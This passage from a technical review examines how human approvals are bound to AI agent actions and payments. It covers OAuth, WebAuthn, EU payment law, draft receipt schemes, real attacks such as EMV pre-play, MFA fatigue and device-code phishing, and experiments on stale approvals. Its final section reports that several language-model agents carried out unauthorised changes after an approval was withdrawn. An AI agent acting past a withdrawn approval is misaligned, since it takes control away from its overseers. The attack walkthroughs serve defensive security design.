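possibilities. Denniss and colleagues take a success chance of 1 in 2³² as the target, which leaves room for five guesses. They recommend that servers limit the rate of attempts for this reason. A correct guess has an unusual result. The guesser can approve the request with his own account, so the victim's television ends up connected to the attacker. For a film service that may merely let the victim buy films at the attacker's expense, but for a device that the approving account can control, it is a serious failure.

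Every response must state how long the two codes last, and the example uses 1,800 seconds. Denniss and colleagues describe the trade-off without giving a figure. The person needs time to find her phone, open the page and log in, but a shorter lifetime makes a code less useful in a fraudulent email. A short lifetime doesn't stop an attacker who is talking to the victim and can supply a new code on the spot.

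A device may also show a QR code that contains both the address and the user code. Scanning it means the person doesn't have to type the code, but typing was the only step that made her look at it. The server should therefore display the code and ask her to check that her device shows the same one, which is the comparison that CIBA uses.

The standard recommends that a device begin a request only when its user prompts it, not automatically, to avoid overloading servers. An agent that starts a device grant whenever its access runs out goes against this advice and accustoms its owner to codes she didn't ask for.

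### The current guidance for two devices

Kasselman and colleagues set out which of these flows to choose. Unlike a draft, their document represents the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Implementers must assess the risk before they let one device approve for another, must choose protections that fit that risk, and should avoid the arrangement if they can't reduce the risk enough.

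Kasselman and colleagues' first choice is a FIDO2/WebAuthn login across two devices, which uses a short-range Bluetooth signal to show that the phone is near the computer. Their second choice is CIBA, for cases where the client can identify the person and the provider can reach her phone. Their last choice is the device grant, which they advise against for anything sensitive, valuable or business-critical. A 4,200-euro payment would normally count as one of these.

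The document lists 17 protections. The one that implementers should include whenever possible is a check that the two devices are close together, which prevents an attacker in one city from collecting approvals in another. This does little for Dana, whose agent runs in a data centre and is never near her phone. Kasselman and colleagues write mainly about a person who begins something on one device and finishes it on another, but when an agent begins on its own, there is no first device for her to be near.

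The protections that still work for Dana restrict who can start a request. The provider can accept requests only from registered machines or only from a particular network. It can also require a phishing-resistant login before anyone starts a request. A company could complete that login once, when it connects the agent to Dana's account, and then tie later requests to that connection.

The list also includes short-lived and single-use codes, along with their drawbacks. An attacker can get around a short lifetime by requesting the code only after the victim has responded to a message. Single use is hard to enforce across servers on several continents, and a person whose session is interrupted needs a new code. To avoid these problems, implementers may accept the same code a few times. This is reasonable for a code that only opens the approval page, but accepting the approval itself more than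 once would allow a second payment, so the two need separate rules.

Short-lived access tokens reduce the damage from a successful attack but do not prevent the attack, and Kasselman and colleagues add that a refresh token largely cancels this benefit. They want the screen to show clearly who started the request, why, and what will happen if the person agrees. The decline button should be the default or at least as prominent as the accept button. They do not expect better screens or user education to be enough on their own. One formal analysis they cite, of the authorisation protocol GNAP, could rule out the stranger's request only by modelling a careful user.

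### Amount and payee in European payment law

European law has gone further than the OAuth standards in binding an approval to its content. Article 4 of the 2018 Delegated Regulation applies when a bank has to use strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent elements from among something the payer knows, has or is. Together, the elements produce an authentication code that the bank may accept only once. It must be impossible to forge the code or to work out a new one from an old one.

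Article 5 requires the link to amount and payee, which the industry calls dynamic linking. It also requires the bank to make the payer aware of both details and to protect them against alteration at every stage, including on the payer's screen. Protecting what the screen shows is important because a code can be correctly tied to a payment that the payer never saw.

When a payer approves a batch of remote payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. Suppose Dana approves 4,200 euros for one supplier and 1,000 for another. If someone swapped the two amounts, the total and the payees would stay the same, so a code linked only to those, the minimum required, would remain valid. The duty to protect the payment data at every stage ought to prevent the swap, but a digest of the complete batch would reveal it.

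The regulation allows at most five failed authentication attempts before a block and requires an online banking session to end after five minutes without activity. It sets no maximum life for the authentication code, so a bank could comply with the single-use rule and still leave an unused code valid for an hour.

Dana's company may fall outside these rules. Article 17 lets banks omit strong customer authentication for payment processes available only to businesses, if the authorities are satisfied that the security is at least equivalent. An invoice agent connected to a bank's corporate payment channel could plausibly qualify. If it did, its designers would have to link approval to payment themselves.

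The Commission proposed a new Payment Services Regulation in June 2023, and Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The proposal keeps the requirement for dynamic linking in remote payments. It also requires dynamic linking, or measures with the same effect, when the customer holds a phone to a terminal and needs the internet to authenticate. The European Banking Authority is to draft the new technical standards.

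### What a WebAuthn signature covers

WebAuthn is the web standard behind passkeys. A website that wants a signature sends the browser a challenge, which should be random and new each time. The browser writes the challenge into a small record, called the client data, together with the origin, which is the address of the site that asked. The page cannot choose what the browser writes there. The authenticator, which may be a phone or a security key, asks for a touch, fingerprint or PIN and then signs

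authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data)

where ‖ means that one follows the other. The authenticator data contain a hash of the site's identifier, a counter, and flags that record whether the user was present and whether the device verified her.

The service checks the signature, the flags, the origin and the challenge. If Dana is on a fraudulent copy of the approval page, the browser records the copy's address as the origin, and the service refuses the signature. This is stronger than a `binding_message` because she doesn't have to notice the difference. A signature from last week fails because it contains last week's challenge, as long as the service accepts each challenge only once and rejects expired ones.

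A passkey signs a challenge without displaying it. The authenticator receives a hash of the client data and cannot recover the challenge, an amount or a payee from it, so even a security key with a screen could not display them. The origin check identifies the site that asked for the signature, but it offers no protection if the genuine approval page shows the wrong payment.

Unlike a login, a confirmation step needs a challenge that is tied to the action being approved. A designer can do this by computing the challenge from the proposed action instead of drawing it at random. The computation must include a nonce, because otherwise two identical payments would have the same challenge and one signature would approve both.

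### Drafts written for agent actions

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes this construction. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF. Such drafts expire after six months at most, and the IETF asks readers to treat them only as work in progress. The IETF's page for the August revision lists Schrock's draft as an individual submission without an RFC stream, so it has no standing as a standard. The scheme's short name, EP, comes from Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol.

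In EP the approver signs a record that exists before she answers. For Dana, its main fields would be:

```
action_hash    SHA-256 of the complete payment order
policy_hash    hash of the exact version of the approval policy
initiator      the invoice agent
approver       Dana
audience       the executor that is to rely on the approval
nonce          at least 128 random bits
issued_at      09:00:02
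expires_at     09:15:02
```

The 15-minute limit follows the draft's example. The software hashes the whole record, and in the version for passkeys and security keys, that hash must be the WebAuthn challenge. Dana's signature therefore covers the deadline as well as the payment. If someone delays her answer until 14:00, the executor finds an expiry time of 09:15:02 in the signed data and refuses. In UT Austin's record, the 15 minutes began when the service received her answer, so the same delay was not detected.

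In Schrock's June revision, a single window now covers both Dana's decision and the payment. A verifier checks that the signature and the execution both fall between `issued_at` and `expires_at`. When Dana signs at 09:06:30, the executor has 8 minutes and 32 seconds left to make the payment. If she had signed after ten seconds, it would have had nearly 15 minutes. A quick approval therefore leaves more time for the facts to change before the payment than a slow one. A company that wants a fixed limit on the time between signature and payment would have to add a second check.

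The revisions show how hard it is to guarantee single use. In June, Schrock wrote that anyone could verify offline that a person had approved an action exactly once. Schrock withdrew that claim in the August revision, under which an approval works at most once among executors that share a record of used approvals. A receipt examined offline can't prove that an independent executor hasn't used the same approval. A receipt still verifies after the approver's key has been revoked, because it is evidence about the moment of approval.

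The August revision also made other fixes. The `audience` field names the intended recipient, and verifiers must compare it with their own configured identity. An earlier revision mentioned an audience in its summary but omitted the field from its example. When a policy needs two approvers, both must now sign the same random value, which is unique to that attempt. Otherwise, someone could combine Dana's signature from one attempt with a colleague's from another and present them as a joint decision.

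Schrock, like Kodathala and colleagues, requires the software to build the display from the hashed data. An optional `display_hash` adds a digest of the displayed content to what Dana signs. OASNT, another individual Internet-Draft, has a comparable claim called `dsp`. According to Schrock, a verifier recalculates `dsp` from the exact text of the display. A matching digest ties the text to the approval but doesn't establish that the text appeared on a screen.

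The agent may give its reason for asking in up to 280 characters, and the approver's signature covers that text too. The reason is part of the signed record that contains the action digest, but the digest does not include it. An auditor can later see what the agent told Dana. Schrock warns that an attacker who controls the agent also controls this text, so the software must show it as plain text and label it as an unverified claim.

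None of this has any effect if the executor doesn't check the receipt. The June revision describes three deployment classes. In the strongest, the system that makes the payment verifies the approval first. In the middle class, a separate layer sits between the agent and the credentials, but someone who controls its code can bypass it. In the weakest, actions run regardless and the receipts are used only for audits. A product could therefore produce valid EP receipts without a working confirmation step.

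The version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google published in September 2025 lets a person sign an intent mandate before the agent has found anything to buy, a case that an action digest cannot cover. The mandate describes what she wants and on what conditions, and it has an expiry time. When she is present for the purchase, she approves a specific cart instead.

When a user gives a mandate in advance, the executor has no exact action to compare with the purchase. It must decide whether the purchase satisfies the mandate's conditions, which is easy for a list of permitted merchants and difficult for a description in ordinary language. A mandate to buy "printer paper when we run low" might also properly lead to several purchases, so instead of allowing a single use, the executor has to keep a count or a budget and reduce it with each purchase. The 2025 data format has an expiry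 field for the intent mandate but no field for the number of uses. The expiry time also matters far more than it does for a payment that is ready to execute, because the approval may wait for days before it is used.

### The requirements side by side

| Standard or draft | What it binds | Single use | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIBA | Client, person and requested scope | Request identifier only | Request 120 s and access token 120 s in the examples; no maximum |
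| Ping Identity's CIBA service | As CIBA, with a text of up to 8 characters | As CIBA | Request 120 s by default, 300 s at most |
| OAuth device grant | The device's request, to whoever types the code | No explicit rule for the codes | 1,800 s in the example; no maximum |
| IETF guidance on two devices | Depends on the flow; proximity where possible | Optional; a few uses of a code allowed | "Short-lived", without a figure |
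| EU Delegated Regulation 2018/389 | Amount and payee | Yes | No maximum for the code |
| NIST SP 800-63B-4, login on a second device | One login attempt | Yes | 10 minutes at most |
| WebAuthn | Challenge and website | If the site accepts each challenge once | 5 minutes suggested for the browser's prompt |
| EP receipts (draft) | Complete action, policy, approver, initiator and recipient | Within one shared record | 15 minutes in the example |
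| AP2 intent mandate (2025 version) | Conditions on a later purchase | No field for it | Expiry set in each mandate |

Several of the figures come from examples and are not defaults. The 120 seconds in Fernandez and colleagues' specification, for instance, appears in a sample message, and the specification gives no reason to choose it over 200. Developers copy examples, though, so these numbers may have more influence than intended.

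The windows also begin and end at different events. CIBA's first 120 seconds include the time the client takes to collect the answer, the ten minutes in the NIST guideline end when the login is complete, and EP's 15 minutes end when the action is executed. Dana's 388 seconds would be too long for the CIBA example and for Ping Identity's maximum, but acceptable under the other three numerical limits on a whole request. This comparison is weak evidence of which limit is safest, because the shorter CIBA window can be followed by an access token that works many times.

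## What reported attacks show about reused and misdirected approvals

Reports of real attacks show which missing approval checks criminals have found worth exploiting. The best-documented cases involve payment cards, login prompts on phones, and codes that a person types to connect another device. In each case, an attacker used a genuine approval for something the person who gave it never intended, without breaking any encryption.

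Most of these reports come from victims, investigators and companies that sell security products, so they cover successful attacks that somebody noticed. They rarely include failed attempts, which are needed to calculate an attack's success rate or how much a fix has reduced it.

### Card approvals collected before the purchase

EMV is the worldwide standard for chip cards. When a customer pays or withdraws cash, the terminal sends the card the amount, the currency, the date and a 32-bit nonce, which EMV calls the "unpredictable number". The card adds a counter that rises by one with each transaction and computes a code over all of this, using a secret key it shares with the issuing bank. The terminal doesn't have the key, so it passes the code to the bank to check.

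A bank that rejects counter values it has already processed will not accept the same code twice, but only the nonce can show that the card computed the code during this transaction.

In *Chip and Skim*, Bond, Choudary and colleagues (2012) trace their doubts about the nonce to a dispute in which HSBC refused to refund a Maltese customer for withdrawals from a cash machine in Majorca. The bank's log listed the unpredictable numbers (nonces) of four transactions made within two minutes. The first 17 bits never changed, and the other 15 were a counter that ran through all its values about every three minutes. Anyone who could predict the number and briefly controlled a card could have the card compute a code in advance and use it at the machine later. Bond and colleagues call this a pre-play attack.

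The official conformance test had required only that four transactions in a row have different numbers, and a counter always passes that test. Bond and colleagues suggest that a hurried developer would even prefer a counter, since a random generator might repeat a number and fail. That risk is tiny. Four numbers form six pairs, so the chance of a repeat is

6 / 2³² ≈ 1.4 in a billion

The more serious fault is that the test could not distinguish a counter from a random generator.

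To find out how common the problem was, the researchers recorded numbers from more than 1,000 transactions at 22 cash machines and five shop terminals. In the 2014 version of the paper, Bond and colleagues report that 11 of the 22 cash machines always set the same five bits to zero, leaving at most 27 random bits. That still allows 134 million values, and the researchers could not statistically establish any further pattern in these machines. Half of the cash machines therefore had a defect in their numbers, but this does not show that a thief could have robbed half of them. The sample also came from the researchers' own area.

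The card's code also did not have to cover the terminal's identity, which made predictable numbers more useful to a thief. A common Visa format included only the terminal's country, so a code collected for one machine could work at any machine of the same type in that country. The `audience` field in Schrock's draft for agent approvals fixes the same omission.

A collected code was valid only for one day, one amount and one country, so the date acted as an expiry time. This gave little protection because the thief could choose all three when collecting the code. An expiry time helps only if the person who obtains the approval cannot set it. In Dana's case, the approval service must choose `expires_at` without any influence from the agent.

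The card's counter was a better limit. Once the customer used the real card again, its counter moved past the collected values, and a bank could refuse them by rejecting any value below the highest it had seen. Banks cannot apply this rule strictly to offline payments, which may arrive out of order. Bond and colleagues also saw some issuers accept the same counter value more than once.

### A good nonce from the wrong party

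The 2014 paper also describes a flaw that better random numbers cannot fix. The issuing bank relies on a nonce chosen by the terminal, so anyone who controls the terminal, or can alter its messages to the bank, can substitute a nonce for which they already have a code. The 1978 Needham-Schroeder protocol had a similar weakness, because B had to accept a package whose freshness only A could check.

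An earlier formal analysis of EMV had missed the flaw. According to Bond and colleagues, the analysis was based on the assumptions that the number was fresh and that the terminal and the bank were one party. The proof may have been correct under those assumptions, but the attack depended on both being false.

EMVCo, the consortium that maintains the standard, addressed the first flaw in April 2012, a few months after the researchers disclosed it, by requiring numbers that nobody could predict from earlier ones and announcing stricter testing. To repair the second flaw, either the bank could supply the nonce, which would add an exchange to each purchase, or the terminal could authenticate the nonce it sends. Almost two years after the disclosure, Bond and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had acted on the second flaw. They recommended that banks at least check the record a card produces at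 the end of a transaction, which shows whether the card received a genuine reply from the bank. This check comes too late to stop the first fraudulent payment but could stop later ones.

More than 1.6 billion cards used the standard at the time, but nobody knows how many thefts involved pre-play. *Be Prepared*, a shorter account by Bond, Choudary and colleagues, says the attack explains several cases reported by cardholders in Spain, Poland and the Baltic states. In one dispute, a customer said he had made a single small purchase, while his bank claimed he had made ten large ones as well. The payments all came from the same terminal but reached the bank through three different acquirers (the banks that process payments for merchants) and described the terminal in different ways, which is good evidence of fraud. The Majorca case is less clear, because industry insiders told the researchers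 that it probably involved malware on the cash machine.

The official figures would have missed many such thefts. When a bank's records showed that someone had entered the PIN, the bank held the customer liable and did not count the payment as a fraud loss. Some banks also destroyed their logs after 90 or 180 days, even during a dispute.

The weakness reappeared in contactless cards. In *Cloning Credit Cards*, Roland and Langer (2013) combined codes collected in advance with an older mode that terminals still accepted to allow a limited number of payments. *First Contact*, a 2019 white paper, also describes pre-play attacks that exploit flaws in the unpredictable number and the counter.

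If Dana's approval service numbered its challenges sequentially, an attacker who held her unlocked phone for a minute could collect signatures for tomorrow's challenges. Including the action digest in each challenge would not prevent this for a monthly bill with a fixed amount, because the attacker could predict the payment as well as the challenge number.

### Login prompts that the user did not start

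In many companies, employees log in by entering a password and then tapping "approve" on a phone, a form of multi-factor authentication (MFA). Anyone who has stolen the password can trigger the same prompt. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes intruders who send hundreds of prompts in a short time, until the user accepts one by accident or to stop the prompts. By September 2022 the method had become common enough for Microsoft and the login company Okta to publish advice against it. Okta (2022) blamed the design of the systems rather than the users, who are "just trying to get their jobs done".

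As with a stranger's payment request sent to Dana, nothing links the prompt to a login that the user began. Giving the user less time to respond would do little, because the intruder can send another prompt when one expires.

The Microsoft blog post *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) uses "simple approval" to mean any response that a user can give without knowing which login it belongs to. This includes entering a PIN on the phone, which is evidence of who is holding the phone but not of who is logging in.

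According to Weinert, Microsoft's studies found that about 1 percent of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If an intruder had the passwords of 100 employees and sent each of them one prompt, the chance that at least one would accept is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent

assuming that they decide independently. It would be wrong to use the same formula for 100 prompts sent to one person. By the tenth prompt, some people are annoyed enough to give in and others have called the help desk. The 1 percent describes only the first prompt.

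### What a two-digit number adds

With number matching, the screen where the login started shows a number, and the user has to type it into their phone. The number typically has two digits, according to the identity company Avatier. An employee who is not logging in has no number to copy and would have to guess. If the system uses all numbers from 00 to 99, a guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. Letting the user choose from three displayed numbers would raise that to 1 in 3.

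If the 1 percent who would have tapped "approve" all type a guess instead, the chance that a single prompt succeeds falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The chance that the intruder with 100 passwords gets in falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent. These figures assume one guess per person. Someone who keeps guessing has a 10 percent chance of hitting the right number within ten prompts and 50 percent within 69, so the system also needs to limit attempts.

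WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), an advisory from the government of Western Australia, concludes that sending many prompts is not effective once users have to enter a number. This is an inference from the design, not a measurement. ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reported that Microsoft made number matching standard for push approvals in its Authenticator app, and Sikich's *Microsoft MFA Update in May 2023* dates the change to that month. A later drop in stolen accounts would, on its own, be weak evidence of the change's effect, since attackers can switch methods and companies may have changed other defences at the same time. A stronger test would compare the share of unrequested prompts that users accepted before and after the change.

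Number matching stops an intruder who sends prompts and hopes the user will approve one, but not an intruder who can tell the user the number while the login is open. Two digits are easy to read out over the phone, and Okta has warned employees about strangers who claim to work for their company.

A user who refuses an unexpected prompt may also have revealed a stolen password, because the system usually sends a prompt only after someone has entered the correct password. WA SOC repeats CISA's advice that companies should investigate refused prompts. Dana's company could also investigate when she refuses a payment that nobody can explain.

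Without a second screen, Dana cannot use number matching in its usual form. She could instead type the last four digits of the supplier's account number from the invoice. A blind guess would succeed one time in 10,000, and a mismatch would also reveal a changed account. This works only if she gets the invoice from somewhere other than the agent.

### Codes that connect someone else's device

In device-code phishing, the attacker starts a device authorization grant, a login method designed for devices such as televisions and printers, and persuades the victim to enter the code it generates. The victim logs in on the genuine page, which gives the attacker's device access to the victim's account.

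Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group that had apparently been using this kind of phishing since August 2024. Its targets included governments, charities, and defence, telecommunications, health and energy organisations in Europe, North America, Africa and the Middle East. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group served Russian interests, and in July 2026 it added that the group was part of Midnight Blizzard, a larger operation. Microsoft had found no flaw in its own code that made the attacks possible, and the login system had worked as specified.

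The group often gained people's trust through messaging apps before inviting them to an online meeting, so a request to log in did not seem unusual. It also used stolen accounts to send similar messages to the victims' colleagues. One approval could therefore lead to several others, and even a complete count of stolen accounts would not show how many separate deceptions the group had needed.

In a later report, published by May 2026, Microsoft describes a much broader campaign that used automation and a phishing kit sold as a service. The attackers compromised many accounts, then concentrated on people with financial or executive roles and searched their mail for pending invoices and bank transfer details. Someone with Dana's job would have been a preferred target. Microsoft says the campaign had a higher success rate than earlier ones, but it doesn't give the rate, the number of victims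 or the number of people who received a message and ignored it. The claim is useful as a warning because Microsoft can see many logins, but nobody outside the company can check it.

### Why expiry does not stop a live relay

Microsoft's device codes expire after 15 minutes, half the time in the standard's example. Earlier attackers put the code in the email, so it had often expired by the time anyone read it. In the newer campaign, the attackers requested the code only when the victim clicked the link, so the 15 minutes began then. Kasselman and colleagues warn of this way around a short lifetime in their guidance on two-device logins, and Microsoft reports that criminals have used it on a large scale.

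Let L be the life of the code, d the delay between its creation and the moment the victim sees it, and h the time the victim needs to log in and type it. The attack can succeed if

d + h ≤ L

When the attacker creates the code on demand, d is close to zero and only h remains. An honest user connecting a television also needs about h, perhaps more, because she has to find her phone first. A time limit too short for the victim would therefore also be too short for the honest user. The same applies if the code is old-fashioned but the victim is on the phone with the attacker and answers at once.

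Shorter codes could still reduce the yield of a bulk campaign that sends its codes in advance. As an illustration, suppose that half of the people who would fall for the message open it within two hours, that they open it at a steady rate, and that typing the code takes almost no time. The share who open it before the code expires is then 1 − 2^(−L/120), with L in minutes:

| Life of the code | Code sent in the email | Code created on demand |
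|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16% | nearly all |
| 15 minutes | 8% | nearly all |
| 5 minutes | 3% | nearly all |

For codes sent in advance, cutting the lifetime from 15 minutes to five removes about two thirds of the successes. This and Microsoft's remark about the 20-minute delay both support using short-lived codes. But the gain lasts only as long as attackers keep sending codes in advance. Creating them on demand requires a server that responds while the victim waits, which costs money and gives defenders something to detect. A kit sold as a service spreads that cost over many customers. A short lifetime is still worth having because it is easy to implement and defeats the least capable attackers, but it should not be the main defence.

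Attackers can also relay messages live between a genuine payment card and a distant terminal, so that the nonce is new and unpredictable and the answer arrives promptly. One variant of EMV includes a defence in which the card and terminal exchange nonces and timing data, and the card signs both. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on contactless payments, Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025) write that neither cards nor terminals seemed to offer this defence yet.

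Measuring response time can expose a relay attack on a card because the chip answers quickly and predictably, so even a small extra delay stands out. People answer too slowly and variably for this to work. Dana took 388 seconds to answer, and a relay over the internet might have added a fraction of a second, so no decision window could distinguish a relayed answer from a direct one.

### Removing the gap between asking and approving

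Microsoft recommends blocking device-code login wherever possible and allowing it only where necessary. If the provider refuses to issue a code, the attacker has nothing to send the victim, however quickly the victim would have responded. Blocking also locks out equipment that has no other way to log in, such as a meeting-room screen. A company can exempt such equipment and still block device-code login for the accounts that approve payments.

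Microsoft also recommends passkeys, which defeat fake login pages because the WebAuthn signature covers the site's address. In device-code phishing, the victim uses the genuine page, so someone who logs in with a passkey and then types the attacker's code still connects the attacker's device. According to the later Microsoft report, victims who were already logged in only had to enter the code and confirm.

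Binding a passkey signature to the website's origin helps only if access goes to the browser session that requested the signature. Ordinary passkey logins meet this condition, as do cross-device logins that check that the two devices are close together. In a cross-device login, the attacker's device would have to request the signature itself, and the check would fail because the victim's phone is not nearby. A company that introduces passkeys but still allows device-code login remains vulnerable, because that login can give access to a different device from the one that requested the signature.

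An extra question on the screen is a weaker defence. Since 2021, Microsoft's Azure logins have asked users to confirm that they are signing in to the app they expect, and the campaigns still succeeded. The reports don't show how many people stopped at that question, so it may have prevented some attacks.

Expiry becomes more useful after a successful attack. According to the later Microsoft report, revoking a user's sessions often cancels only the refresh tokens and leaves existing access tokens valid for up to an hour. In some cases, the attackers set up lasting access within ten minutes. Microsoft therefore advises companies to disable a stolen account temporarily. If Dana's executor checked with the approval service before each payment, a revocation would apply to the next payment without waiting for the hour to pass.

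## Experiments on approvals that go stale before the agent acts

An approval can come from the right person, for the right action, and still be out of date when the executor uses it. Programmers know this fault from file systems as time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. A privileged program checks that it may write to the file with a certain name, then opens whatever file has that name. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, point out that a file name is not a stable reference, because someone can make it point to another file between the check and the opening. The usual fixes are to open the file early and do everything through that handle, or to combine the check and the use in one operation.

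A confirmation step adds a person's response time to the gap between check and use. A language model may need ten seconds to plan an action, while Dana needed 388 seconds to approve one. Cloudflare's *human in the loop* documentation gives "months or years" as the typical wait for one kind of approval.

Most experimental evidence on stale approvals comes from Santos-Grueiro's 2026 preprint, which combines a review of repaired vulnerabilities, a rule with machine-checked proofs, and several tests on agents and services.

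### Seventeen repaired faults

Santos-Grueiro collected advisories, the notices vendors often publish when they fix a vulnerability, from three agent products: OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. An advisory counted only if it named a fixed version, an approval or standing permission, and a lasting effect outside the scope of that permission. Seventeen qualified, and four arguable cases were excluded.

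In 12 of the 17, nothing changed between approval and execution. The product ran something the approval didn't cover, such as the same program with other arguments, a different program, or the same command in another directory or on another machine. No expiry time, however short, would have prevented these. They lacked a binding between the approval and the complete action, or a display that showed that action in full.

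In the other five, an old approval still worked after somebody rewrote a script, edited a configuration entry, changed what a name pointed to or tightened the policy. A short use window would have limited the exposure, but the vendors chose more direct fixes, each of which checks one particular fact, usually at execution. The vendors classified four of these five as TOCTOU faults, and none of the 12.

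The ratio of 12 to 5 is weak evidence about agents in general, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw. Some of the sorting also required judgement. A language-model agent that applied the same rules independently matched 18 of 21 decisions about which advisories to include.

### What four frameworks do with an approval

Developers usually build agents on a framework, a software library that runs the model and its tools. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation, the framework saves the state of a run, waits for a person's decision and resumes later. If the model proposes several actions in one turn, the default mode presents them together and expects the decisions in the same order. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain 1.4.4 matches decisions to actions by position, then runs each approved call without rereading the approval or any outside facts. OpenHands, a framework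 for coding agents, runs all pending actions once the user confirms, without rereading anything. LangGraph, which LangChain uses to save and resume runs, stores approvals with no expiry time and no way to withdraw them.

Since version 1.4.6, LangChain has also offered a mode in which each decision carries the identifier of the pause it answers. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default. It prevents decisions listed in the wrong order from approving the wrong action, but the identifier doesn't show whether Dana's invoice is still open.

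The same documentation also warns of a timing problem. A developer can write a test that decides which calls need approval, and LangChain runs this test again when it resumes. If the call no longer needs approval the second time, it goes ahead even if the person has refused it. Suppose the test requires approval only for payments above the current limit, and somebody raises the limit above the proposed payment while Dana is deciding. If she refuses, the executor still makes the payment. The test should therefore depend only on the proposed call, which stays the same while the agent waits.

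According to Santos-Grueiro, the OpenAI Agents SDK looks up the decision at execution using the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, which works much like an action digest. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation describes an option that extends one approval to all later calls of the same tool in that run. This wider approval survives when the developer saves and reloads the run. For approvals that "may sit for a while", OpenAI suggests storing a version marker with the saved run so that it resumes with compatible code. The marker protects against changes to the agent's own software, but not against outside changes such as the withdrawal of an invoice.

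### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. At the instant of execution, at least one complete justification must hold for the exact effect. It has five parts, which for Dana's payment could look like this:

| Part | Question at the moment of payment |
|---|---|
| Live grant | Does Dana's approval still stand? |
| Current facts | Is the invoice still open, in the version she approved? |
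| Finished dependencies | If a second person must sign, has he done so? |
| Exact binding | Is this the payment order she approved? |
| Eligible path | Is this payment run still active, or has someone cancelled it? |

The grant and the binding are compulsory. A policy may omit the other three when an action has no such conditions.

Different services often hold the answers, and asking them one at a time can produce a false yes. In the preprint's example, an agent wants to change a support ticket that has had two approvals:

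| | Given for ticket version | Does the approval still stand? | Is that version current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | 7 | yes | no, the ticket is now at version 8 |
| Approval 4 | 8 | no, its owner revoked it | yes |

If a check looks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version, a different row satisfies each test. The check then lets the change through, even though no live approval covers version 8. Nothing was forged, and both records are accurate. The rule requires a single approval that meets every condition, but the check only confirmed that each condition was met by some approval.

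The fix is to label each piece of evidence with the justification it belongs to and refuse to combine evidence from different justifications. This rule also helps the user. If approval 4 were still valid, it would be enough on its own, even though approval 3 is stale. A simpler design records the ticket's version in the approval itself.

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that when a policy requires current facts, every accepted justification contains a live approval given for the current version. The result depends on services reporting truthfully and never reusing a label. Mixed evidence occurred only in constructed cases, so there is no sign yet that it has caused a real failure.

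CommitGate is the preprint's implementation. It sits in front of the executor, collects signed claims from the services and selects a complete justification. The executor then repeats the check in the same operation as the write. In one test, three small services each faced four kinds of unauthorised attempt and four kinds of authorised one:

| Defence | Unauthorised effects, of 12 | Authorised effects, of 12 |
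|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Recheck of the resource just before execution | 9 | 12 |
| Full check inside the write | 0 | 12 |
| CommitGate, then the full check inside the write | 0 | 12 |

The separate recheck missed every change that came after it had passed. The methods in the last two rows are equally safe, so the protection comes from the executor's final check, not from the extra component. CommitGate mainly helps services with different policies share the same selection code, and it reports which piece of evidence is missing. It added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

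### A reservation between two services

Running the full check inside the write is straightforward when one service holds both the approval and the resource. Dana's approval and the bank credentials are in different places, so the executor can't lock her approval while it pays. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, a short-lived token that the approval service issues after checking that her approval is still valid. The reservation specifies the exact action and the version of the resource, and contains an expiry time and a nonce. The executor uses up the reservation in the same operation as the payment.

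Let T be the life of the reservation and e the largest error of either service's clock. If the approval service's clock is fast by e, the expiry time it writes down is T + e after the true moment of issue. If the executor's clock is slow by e, it goes on accepting the reservation for another e after that. The latest possible use after issue is therefore

T + 2e = 60 + 2 × 2 = 64 seconds

for a one-minute reservation and clocks within two seconds of true time.

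If Dana withdraws her approval one second after the reservation is issued, the executor can still make the payment up to 63 seconds later, because it doesn't check the approval again. In a test with simulated time, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10, set to expire at tick 12, and the owner withdrew the approval at tick 11. The reservation still worked at tick 12 and failed at tick 13. The executor can also still pay after the payment run is cancelled, because the approval service checks the path only when it issues the reservation. Making a withdrawal take effect immediately requires reservations that the approval service can revoke, or a transaction that spans both services.

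The 64 seconds start when the service issues the reservation, not when Dana answers. If the executor requests its reservation only when her payment reaches the front of the queue, it will detect any withdrawal made before then, even if her approval is 14 minutes old. A company can therefore give approvals a generous use window while keeping the period in which withdrawals go unchecked short.

The bound is proved for a model. In the tests with real services, every withdrawal came before the reservation, so the tests didn't measure what happens under load when a withdrawal comes while the reservation is active.

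### What five models did when the approval changed

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents can notice that an approval has gone stale, since the executor's check would matter less if they could. Five models were each given 18 tasks on local services, with instructions that allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In each changed run, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact behind it after the agent's first preparation or write. Each task had two such changes, giving 36 cases per model. The agent received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool for requesting the current status.

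The table shows how often the agent completed the task through an unauthorised effect when the service did not enforce the rule:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

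Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's security filter blocked many of the runs. Which runs it blocked depended on the task, so the remaining cases are not a random sample.

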